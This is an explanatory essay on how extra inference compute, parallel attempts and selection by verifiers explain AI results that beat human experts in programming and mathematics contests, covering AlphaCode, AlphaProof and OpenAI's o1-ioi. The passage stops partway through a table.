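# Computing power, repeated attempts and selection behind AI results that beat human experts

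## What extra computing buys when a model answers

Between 2022 and 2026, AI systems reached and then passed the top human scores in mathematical olympiads, programming contests and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from a great deal of text and then answer questions by producing more text. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of computation, but it is done once. The model also uses computation every time it answers a question, and this is called inference compute. Whoever runs the model decides how much to use, by letting it work on each problem for a second or several hours and by running one copy or thousands.

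Many of the record results used a lot of extra computing when the model answered. This makes them hard to interpret, because the same score can come from a model that usually solves such problems or from one that rarely does but made many attempts, with some way of picking out the good one. Telling the two apart requires a few definitions and one short formula.

### Three ways to spend more

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Each token requires another round of computation, so a model that writes more before it answers also computes more. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of evaluating (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, but strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, never got it right when they answered immediately. Models did much better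 when told to work step by step, which led them to write out the factoring and cancelling.

An attempt (or sample) is one complete run of a model on a problem, from the question to a final answer. The most direct way to use more computing power is to make a single attempt longer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write out long chains of working, and they offer a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls the length. Anthropic says its version controls how many tokens its Claude models use on a response. The levels run from low to max, and Anthropic warns in its *Migration guide* that max may bring diminishing returns and can lead to overthinking on simple tasks. Anthropic also states that a single response from Claude Fable 5.1 can be at most 128,000 tokens long, which is about the length of a novel.

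Parallel sampling means running many attempts at the same problem at the same time. A model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ, and some may succeed where others fail. Google sells a product based on this idea, Gemini 3 Deep Think. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) credits the product's 45.1% score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once.

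The remaining option is a refinement loop, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own attempts over several rounds. This can lower accuracy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the net effect in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* If p is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by (1 − p)r − pd. This is positive only when p is below r/(r + d). A loop that repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones therefore helps a model whose initial accuracy is below about 67% and hurts one that starts above that.

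People also combine these methods. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) calls systems that sample in parallel and then refine "hybrid". In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no strategy was always best, though the best available result for a given type of model kept rising with the computing budget.

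### What repeated attempts do to the odds

Call the chance that one attempt, taken at random, is correct the per-attempt success rate, p. Researchers also write it pass@1. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt is right, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This quantity is the coverage: the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which.

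| Per-attempt success rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. At a success rate of 0.001%, 1,000 attempts bring coverage to only about 1%, and reaching 99% takes some 460,000. As a rule of thumb, 63% coverage takes 1/p attempts, where p is the success rate of a single attempt, so a problem the model solves a tenth as often needs ten times as many attempts. Real problem sets contain both easy and hard problems. Once the easy ones are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation, according to *Towards Better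 Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

To measure coverage, researchers usually sample more attempts than they need and count the correct ones. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, samples n = 256 attempts per problem, counts the c correct ones, and calculates the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the 256 would include no correct ones. The estimate of pass@k is one minus that probability.

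The formula applies to one problem at a time, and an average over a whole test can mislead. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) imagine two models that both average 50% on single attempts. Model A has an even chance on every problem, while model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. With ten attempts per problem, A solves 99.9% of the test, but B still solves 50%, however many attempts it makes. How much a model gains from repeated attempts therefore depends on how its failures are spread across problems, which a pass@1 score doesn't show.

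Coverage also counts problems that a model gets right by luck. One of the test sets that Dragoi and colleagues used has only 30 different answers, and a small model given 8,192 attempts per problem got every problem right at least once. They propose counting only the problems that a model gets right in at least a fixed share of its attempts. On unfamiliar variants of problems from the same collection, the small model solved about 15% in at least one-fifth of its attempts, and about 1% in at least four-fifths.

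The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. This holds for separate runs of one model on one question, but not for a refinement loop, in which attempts build on each other's notes.

### Choosing which attempt to submit

Handing in 500 contradictory answers doesn't solve a contest problem, so coverage counts only if selection, the choice of which attempts to submit, picks the right one. Best-of-n means making n attempts and submitting the one that a selection rule ranks highest. The verifier is whatever judges the attempts before submission.

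Yang and colleagues split final accuracy into coverage times conversion. Coverage is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and conversion is the chance of submitting a correct answer when there is one. In their test, the model GLM-5 wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems and then chose among them. It produced a correct program for 88 problems but submitted a correct one for 55.

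The simplest selection rule is a majority vote, which submits the most common final answer. It needs short answers that a computer can compare, so it suits numerical problems but doesn't work for proofs. If the right answer turns up once in a hundred attempts and a wrong answer turns up twice, the vote selects the wrong one, and more attempts at those rates only make that result more certain.

In programming, one can run each candidate on test cases. Across five models and 500 problem runs, Yang and colleagues found at least one correct program among the candidates in 457 runs, and choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave a correct one in 453. Mathematics has a stricter test, the formal proof checker, which is a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. To use one, a person or model must write the problem and the proof in the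 checker's language, and the formal statement must match the original question.

Where neither exists, developers use models to choose among the attempts. A scoring model is trained to give each attempt a number between 0 and 1, and the attempt with the highest number is selected. In self-grading, the model that produced the attempts compares them itself. Self-grading did badly on those 500 programming runs, with 376 correct submissions, mostly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first program in those cases raised the count to 437. In mathematics, self-grading with the same fallback got 186 of 292 right, compared with 182 for a vote, a difference small enough to be chance.

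A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false accept) or reject a right one (a false reject). False rejects waste attempts, but false accepts are worse because they accumulate as the search grows. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and one in a hundred wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are right, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 0.001% are right, about one accepted answer in a thousand is right. Brute repetition on very hard problems therefore needs a nearly perfect verifier, which makes it far better suited to domains that have one.

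### What the clock leaves out

Announcements of contest results often give the wall-clock time a system took, which is the time from start to finish, however many machines were working. This is a poor measure of the computing used when attempts run in parallel. Under a five-hour limit, a system that spends the full time on one attempt uses five hours of machine time. If it runs 1,000 such attempts side by side, it uses 5,000 hours of machine time, or close to seven months, but the wall-clock time is still five hours.

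A full account of a result needs the wall-clock time, the tokens generated, the number of attempts, the selection rule and the cost, because each provides information the others leave out. Token counts reflect work that wall-clock time doesn't show, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. The number of attempts shows how much repetition there was, but not how long each attempt ran. Without the selection rule, readers can't tell whether the method would work on a problem that has no easy way to check answers.

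Comparing methods by cost takes every model call into account, including those spent on judging, and repeated attempts can compare poorly with a single answer from a stronger model. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues ran a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, once per problem and got 46 right at 5.1 cents each. Three attempts plus self-grading raised that to 52, at 17.6 cents. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, answered once and got 57, at 10.3 cents. But the comparison depends on current prices. DeepSeek charges about half as much off-peak, and at that rate the three attempts and the grading cost 8.8 cents, less than the single answer from Opus.

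### Better attempts, or more of them

Search amplification is the part of a score that comes from making many attempts and selecting among them, rather than from the quality of a typical attempt. A model that scores 90% might succeed on 85% of single attempts, with repetition adding the rest, or on only 5%, with a large search and a good verifier accounting for most of the score. Measuring amplification requires the per-attempt success rate of the same model at the same reasoning effort. The distinction matters because amplification depends on a verifier and on someone willing to pay for the search, while better single attempts also help with work that nobody can check easily.

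In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster" (Bostrom's definition, as given in Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). His example, reprinted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is an emulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

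No contest result amounts to any of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, since he had general ability in mind, but they are useful as an analogy. Parallel sampling loosely resembles the collective form. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes a collective as having members that interact and as being strongest on tasks that divide into parts, whereas best-of-n copies each work on the whole problem without exchanging information. A fast enough machine could also run the same attempts one after another and finish at the same moment, so the speed and collective forms are much the same for this kind of search. The closest equivalent to an improvement in quality is a higher success rate per attempt, with the length of each attempt held fixed. Some researchers do not separate the forms at all. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,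 2026) allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, and requires it to outperform large collectives of human experts.

A long single attempt contains its own trial and error. Xiang and colleagues give the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution fits in a few sentences, yet only a handful of the 600-odd contestants found it, mostly by drawing, guessing and abandoning ideas that don't appear in the finished proof. Xiang and colleagues argue that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 carry out a similar search inside one chain of text. That can be more efficient than separate attempts, because failed approaches remain in the text the model is working from, while separate attempts may all repeat the same one.

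*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looked for this behaviour in the working of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 8,262 problems. R1's working contained self-directed questions, changes of viewpoint and reconciliation of conflicting ideas much more often than that of an ordinary model from the same family, even in chains of similar length. Another AI model labelled these behaviours, so the counts are approximate. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention on a smaller version of R1. Boosting one internal feature, linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", raised accuracy on a number puzzle from 27% to 55% and also increased checking and backtracking. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern of exploring, committing and reversing in a small model that reasons without writing anything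 down, although on only 260 multiple-choice questions.

What counts as "one attempt" is therefore partly a convention, and a result from a single attempt still needs its token count. Training also affects how one attempt compares with many. Zhou studied a common method in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever succeeded. This method can raise the success rate per attempt while lowering coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, at 256 attempts, because the trained model loses some of the rare successes that many attempts used to find.

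## 2022 to 2024: many attempts and an outside check

The first contest results left little doubt about what counted as one attempt. AlphaCode, which the AI company DeepMind built for programming contests and presented in 2022, wrote each program directly, in at most 768 tokens and with no written reasoning beforehand. Almost all of these programs were wrong, but the system still did respectably because it could write up to a million of them per problem and discard most of the bad ones using little computing power.

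### AlphaCode, step by step

Entrants in a typical contest get five to ten problems and about three hours. They send their programs to a server that runs them on hidden tests, and they lose points for wrong submissions and for slowness. Each problem also comes with at least one public example test, which gives an input and its correct output. AlphaCode checked its programs against these example tests.

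Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained language models on 715 gigabytes of public code, and then on correct and incorrect solutions to about 13,000 contest problems. Given a new problem, the system generated many programs, half in Python and half in C++. Because a million similar programs would be of little use, the developers put a random difficulty rating and random topic tags into each prompt to make the programs more varied.

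The system then filtered the programs by running each one on the example tests and discarding those that failed, about 99% of them. This left no programs for roughly one problem in ten, and thousands or tens of thousands for many others.

Many of the surviving programs did the same thing with different code, and submitting two of those would waste a submission. So a second model wrote new test inputs, for which nobody knew the correct outputs. The system ran the survivors on these inputs and clustered programs that produced identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, and stopped at ten. This order worked best, probably because correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways. The method is effectively a majority vote on behaviour, so it doesn't need a short final answer to compare.

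Li and colleagues simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten contests from December 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest website. Each had more than 5,000 participants. With AlphaCode limited to ten submissions per problem, an average of 54.3% of participants did better than it did. Its estimated rating of 1238 was in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. Codeforces doesn't limit submissions to ten. Without that limit, the average share of participants who did better fell to 48.8%, but AlphaCode made nearly 29 submissions for each problem it solved.

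The rank also depended on hardware, because contests penalise slow answers and a system that needs to generate a vast number of programs answers sooner with more chips. With the same programs, AlphaCode's average position would have been 48.4% with no time penalty and 77.2% with the maximum penalty, where a lower percentage is a better rank.

On a set of 117 past problems, with ten submissions allowed per problem, the best version solved 21.0% after writing 1,000 programs for each problem, 26.2% after 10,000, 31.8% after 100,000 and 34.2% after a million. When the developers removed the filter and picked the ten programs at random, writing more programs did not raise the share solved.

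A comparison in the same paper isolates the effect better. Codex, an earlier code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 4.1% of a set of introductory problems with one attempt. Its coverage with 1,000 attempts was 25.0%. When the example tests filtered those 1,000 programs and Codex could submit only one, it solved 22.8%. Most of that score therefore came from search amplification, and this simple filter preserved nearly all of the gain. The absolute figures are probably too high. Li and colleagues manually checked 50 problems from this collection that one of their own models had apparently solved, and found that 60% of the solutions passed the tests but were wrong.

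### A hundred attempts in place of a million

AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes much the same procedure with a much better model, a version of Gemini Pro. The system again wrote up to a million programs per problem. This time the example tests removed about 95% of them, leaving about 50,000. The system kept the ten largest clusters of the remaining programs, and a scoring model, also based on Gemini Pro, chose the most promising program in each.

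AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants.

AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 programs per problem to match what AlphaCode did with a million. Better selection can't explain much of this. If 5% of programs pass the example tests, 100 attempts leave about five candidates, and the system could submit ten. With so few attempts there is usually little left to select, so most of the improvement must come from better programs. This is a clear early case of higher quality per attempt replacing search, but it doesn't show a 10,000-fold reduction in computing, because the report doesn't say how much computing each system used per program.

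Google DeepMind used the saving to raise AlphaCode 2's score rather than to cut costs. The score still rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in attempts, and the contest results used the full million. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its report that the system needed a lot of trial and error and was "too costly to operate at scale".

### What happens with ordinary models

AlphaCode was a specialised system. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether repeated attempts alone would do the same for models that anyone could download. They used two sets of mathematical word problems (the school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH), a set of problems to prove in Lean, the AlphaCode team's CodeContests programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, in which a model must fix reported bugs in real software. They generated up to 10,000 independent attempts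 per problem, or up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt takes a long series of steps with software tools.

Coverage rose steadily almost everywhere.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Coverage | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |

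The best single-attempt score on SWE-bench Lite was then 43%, from a system that combined two much stronger models. Repeated attempts could also cost less. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

These results depended on a very helpful check. Brown and colleagues counted a bug as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, which decide whether an answer is right. A programmer with a new bug doesn't have those tests. The 57% for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, surely includes some luck, since only the final answer has to match for a MATH problem to count as solved. To check for luck in a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Brown and colleagues read the working behind 105 right answers to the school-level problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90%.

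Extra attempts helped much less when there was no outside check to pick out the right answer. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, meaning the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of picking an answer: a majority vote, a scoring model, and a vote weighted by the model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

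Where tests existed, they also sometimes rejected correct solutions. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could give different results for the same program. Of 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues examined, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct, often because the problem allowed several right outputs and the tests accepted only one.

### Why the average curve is so smooth

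Brown and colleagues noticed that their coverage curves often followed a simple formula, a power law:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the test. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so the formula describes how fast that share shrinks.

The average failure rate across problems falls surprisingly slowly, as a power law in the number of attempts k. For any one problem with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, far faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this on 128 MATH problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each problem's failure rate did fall exponentially and that the power law appeared only in the average.

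Model A in the example from Dragoi and colleagues has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so only about 0.1% of the problems remain unsolved after ten attempts. If the success rates instead ranged evenly from 0 to 1, the average for a single attempt would still be 50%, but the share unsolved after k attempts, which is the average of (1 − p)^k, would be exactly 1/(k + 1). That leaves about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. The easy problems are solved almost immediately, and from then on the average depends on the few with very low success rates.

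Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. The average share of problems left unsolved follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the number of problems with success rate near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero. A smaller b means more very hard problems and a slower search. Halving that share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts: twice as many when b is 1, four times when it is one-half and sixteen times when it is one-quarter.

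The model doesn't change between the first attempt and the ten-thousandth, so a smooth curve doesn't mean that it is gradually learning to solve hard problems. The curve reflects the mix of problems in the test, and it may not carry over to a test with a different mix.

It also matters whether the hardest problems have tiny success rates or none. Eight models from the Pythia family solved no CodeContests problems with 10,000 attempts each, but that many failures cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the success rates they can't measure by fitting a distribution to those they can. On artificial data, where they knew the true exponent, this cut the relative error by about a factor of ten compared with fitting the curve directly. On a real test, the method depends on the assumption that problems with success rates too low to measure follow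 the same pattern as the rest.

### When the check lets wrong answers through

All of this concerns coverage. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines what happens when a system keeps trying until a program passes imperfect tests.

Suppose that 2% of a weak model's programs are right, and another 1% are wrong but pass the check. Two-thirds of the programs that pass are therefore right. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be right. A strong model that gets 70% right on the first try therefore stays ahead however many attempts the weak one makes, even if the weak one's computing is free.

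To see whether this happens in practice, Stroebl and colleagues used two versions of HumanEval and MBPP, which are standard collections of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and the much more thorough tests from the later versions to determine whether a program was correct. On HumanEval, they drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

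The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. These errors put weaker models at a further disadvantage, beyond their low success rate, and several could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited computing power. The usual coverage curves don't show the errors because they use the same tests to select a program and to mark it.

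Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for wrong programs that pass the check. If a right program earns one point and a wrong one that passes loses four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computing. Easy tasks yield a right program within a few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved after that are the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

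The argument is sound, but the height of the ceiling depends on the tests. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and better tests can raise the ceiling a lot. When Li and colleagues built CodeContests, they generated extra tests by altering existing inputs and keeping those on which 30 known solutions agreed. Together with the removal of problems that had too few tests, this cut the share of false solutions from 62% to 4%. The ceiling applies to a system that submits the first program to pass, whereas AlphaCode compared the passing programs with one another and had ten submissions, so it could recover from a false accept. The ceiling also doesn't apply when solutions are verified by a proof checker, which Stroebl and colleagues treat as free of false accepts.

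### How much of the gain can a selector keep?

Later work measured coverage and selection separately. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, on SWE-bench Verified, another version of the bug-fixing benchmark. One attempt fixed 67.0% of the bugs. With eight attempts per bug, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the bugs, and a selector that had no access to the hidden tests chose a correct one for 76.4%. Selection therefore achieved 9.4 of the 12 percentage points that perfect selection would have added, or 78%.

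The selector has two parts, critics and comparators, both of them AI models. Critics assess each candidate on its own and can reject it. Comparators then look at the remaining candidates in pairs and vote for the better one, and the candidate that wins the most pairings goes forward. Comparators can be useful even if they are often wrong. If a comparator picks the right candidate 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent votes will be right about 98% of the time. The votes have to be independent, though. If a model makes the same error about a program every time, the majority will be wrong too.

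Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that more attempts can't give a selector the ability to recognise good answers. They use a deliberately simple case in which every option but one is good and nothing indicates which one is bad. Coverage is nearly perfect from the first attempt, but no amount of sampling helps the selector tell a good option from the bad one.

One of their experiments comes close to showing this directly. They used a fixed set of attempts by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, so coverage stayed the same, and changed only what the selector could read. When it could read more of the software around each bug, its edge over a coin toss rose from 4 points to 9, and the share of the available gain that it kept rose from 24% to 40%.

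On difficult MATH problems, the selector kept 85% of the available gain, far more than a majority vote did. In 2024, Brown and colleagues had found that selection kept almost none of the gain on MATH, but they used a weaker model, cruder selection and thousands more attempts, so the difference between the two results isn't a clean measure of progress. Selecting the right answer is still difficult. In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the right place to click in a screenshot. Eight attempts raised coverage by 5.1 to 11.0 points over a single prediction, but choosing the most central of the eight positions recovered almost none of that gain. The right position often appeared only once or twice among the eight.

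### AlphaProof and a check with almost no false accepts

In July 2024 Google DeepMind applied a very large search with a nearly perfect verifier to the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports complete solutions to four of the six problems, which earned 28 out of 42 points. The threshold for a gold medal was 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

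Two systems shared the work, with AlphaGeometry 2 handling the geometry problem. It pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies the rules of geometry mechanically. Geometry proofs often depend on adding a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. Here the system added one point, which created several pairs of similar triangles. It finished 19 seconds after receiving the problem in the formal language it uses.

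AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. It works in the proof checker Lean, where a proof is a series of commands called tactics, such as "argue by induction", that each change what remains to be proved. *AlphaProof Paper*, notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the developers, describes proving a theorem as a game in which the moves are tactics and each position is an unfinished proof. This let the team reuse the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess and Go. A language model suggests tactics, and a tree search explores where they lead. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need proof, and the search scores such a position by its hardest part.

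AlphaProof needed many formal problems to learn from, but few people write mathematics in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaProof had 80 million formal problems for general practice. Even an inaccurate translation could be useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. AlphaProof then learned from each proof that Lean accepted.

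For the contest itself, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, which removed the main way a correct Lean proof could prove the wrong statement. For problems that asked for a value or a formula, the system generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove each one.

If the search failed, AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of the problem, trained on them, and returned to the original as it improved. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2024) relayed some examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving the statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. Because this training specialised the model in one problem, its chance of success p changed between attempts, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which assumes a fixed p, doesn't apply.

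The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each.

AlphaProof also took a great deal of hardware. Google DeepMind published its methods in *Nature* in November 2025, and *NanoProof* (2026), a paper about a much smaller prover, lists the computing reported for AlphaProof. Translating the training problems took 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and the main training took 80,000. On a benchmark of 244 problems, training on variations took another 500 TPU-days for each problem, equivalent to about 170 chips running for three days. The amount for the olympiad may have been different.

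The tree search alone takes far less computing than the extra training. *Formal Conjectures*, a 2026 benchmark paper, tested a slightly updated AlphaProof without that training, and an attempt with 16,000 search steps took about 0.8 TPU-hours. The extra training used 12,000 TPU-hours per problem, roughly 15,000 times as much, ignoring differences between generations of chip. So nearly all of the computing that AlphaProof could use on one hard problem went into making the model better at that problem.

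### Search or quality: what people concluded

The people who built the sampling systems didn't expect sampling alone to improve results much further. In 2022, Li and colleagues observed that better models gained more from each tenfold increase in attempts, and they proposed improving the models to counter the explosive growth in the number of attempts needed. AlphaCode 2 confirmed their view within two years. Brown and colleagues were more hopeful about repeated attempts, which they saw as a way to get good results from weak, cheap models wherever answers can be checked. Stroebl and colleagues replied, in effect, that most checks are less reliable than they look. The evidence from the time favours Stroebl and colleagues on tasks without a near-perfect check.

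The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped to mark AlphaProof's solutions, called one construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". The research group Epoch AI was less impressed in an essay written shortly before the 2025 olympiad. It examined AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. People solve it by establishing general properties of the function and building on them. AlphaProof repeatedly applied the given condition, in a long case-by-case analysis unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide. Epoch AI called this style "grind it out" and doubted that it would lead far in mathematics.

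The two problems that AlphaProof missed support that interpretation to some extent. Both were in combinatorics, and in Epoch AI's view neither could be solved by long, routine work. The essay's author also gave one of them to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini-high 100 times, and it failed every time. That result suggests a success rate below about 3%, though it can't show whether a longer search would have worked.

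Epoch AI gave the three days little weight, arguing that whether a system can solve a problem at all matters more than how long it takes, and that engineers can usually make it faster afterwards. In July 2025, a single Google model reached gold within the contest's time limit and without hand translation. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, called that "much more impressive" than the 2024 result. Epoch AI is right that speed often improves later, but a system that must train for days on one problem, after people have translated it, gives much less evidence of how well it would do on a new one.

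## 2024 to 2025: trained reasoning in programming contests

AlphaCode needed up to a million programs per problem because it wrote each one without first working through the problem, and almost all were wrong. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, reasons at length before it settles on a program. It was trained to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The training made single attempts much better. It also started a dispute over whether models learn to solve new problems this way or only need fewer attempts on problems they would otherwise have solved in a few hundred.

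### How practice makes attempts longer

In this kind of training, a model makes several attempts at a problem and an automatic check marks each one right or wrong. The training then makes the model more likely to produce the right attempts and less likely to produce the wrong ones. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In programming, the check runs the code against a set of tests, and in mathematics it compares the result with a known answer, so nobody has to write out worked solutions.

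A common version, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one the weight

(r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts out of eight are right, each of those gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

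Attempts get longer during training even though the formula doesn't reward length. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that more tokens let a model solve a problem in smaller steps, so long attempts are right more often than short ones. Long attempts therefore get positive weights on average, and training makes them more common.

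Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tested a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance on 456 hard contest problems as it was trained. Its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens per attempt. One run levelled off at about 33% when the average attempt reached 70,000 tokens. Another run, in which the model had first practised judging whether programs were correct, reached 38% at a similar length. By comparison, AlphaCode's programs had at most 768 tokens.

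In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compares its models on simulated Codeforces contests. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, got a rating of 808, better than 11% of competitors. An early version of o1 got 1258 and the finished o1 got 1673, better than 89%. AlphaCode's estimated rating, on older contests, was 1238.

o1 can also run code, so a single attempt may include writing a program, testing it on the examples and fixing it. AlphaCode's developers had to do that filtering outside the model.

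### The informatics olympiad of 2024

OpenAI then trained o1 further on programming and entered the result, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours for six problems and could make up to 50 submissions for each. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, which are usually easier or more restricted versions of the full problem.

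The selection method resembled AlphaCode's but was more elaborate:

1. OpenAI wrote a separate version of the problem for each subtask and sampled 10,000 programs from o1-ioi.
2. The model wrote generators for random test inputs, and also validators to check that the inputs obeyed the subtask's rules. An input counted if at least 75% of the validators accepted it.
3. The system ran the programs on 256 of these inputs and clustered those whose outputs all matched.
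4. It scored each program with a learned scoring function and subtracted points for failing the public examples or for errors on the generated inputs. A cluster's score was the average of its members, less a penalty for every submission already made from it. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down. Once it had solved a subtask, it discarded programs for harder ones that disagreed with the known solution on the easier inputs.

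With this method, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

At that higher limit, the official judge does the selecting, so the score of 362 is effectively o1-ioi's coverage in points. Submitting everything scored 206 points more than choosing at random, and the selection method recovered 57 of those points, or 28%. The model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system couldn't pick them out in 50 tries.

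OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs for each problem from a single prompt, without splitting the problem into subtasks, and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation.

| System | Programs sampled | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
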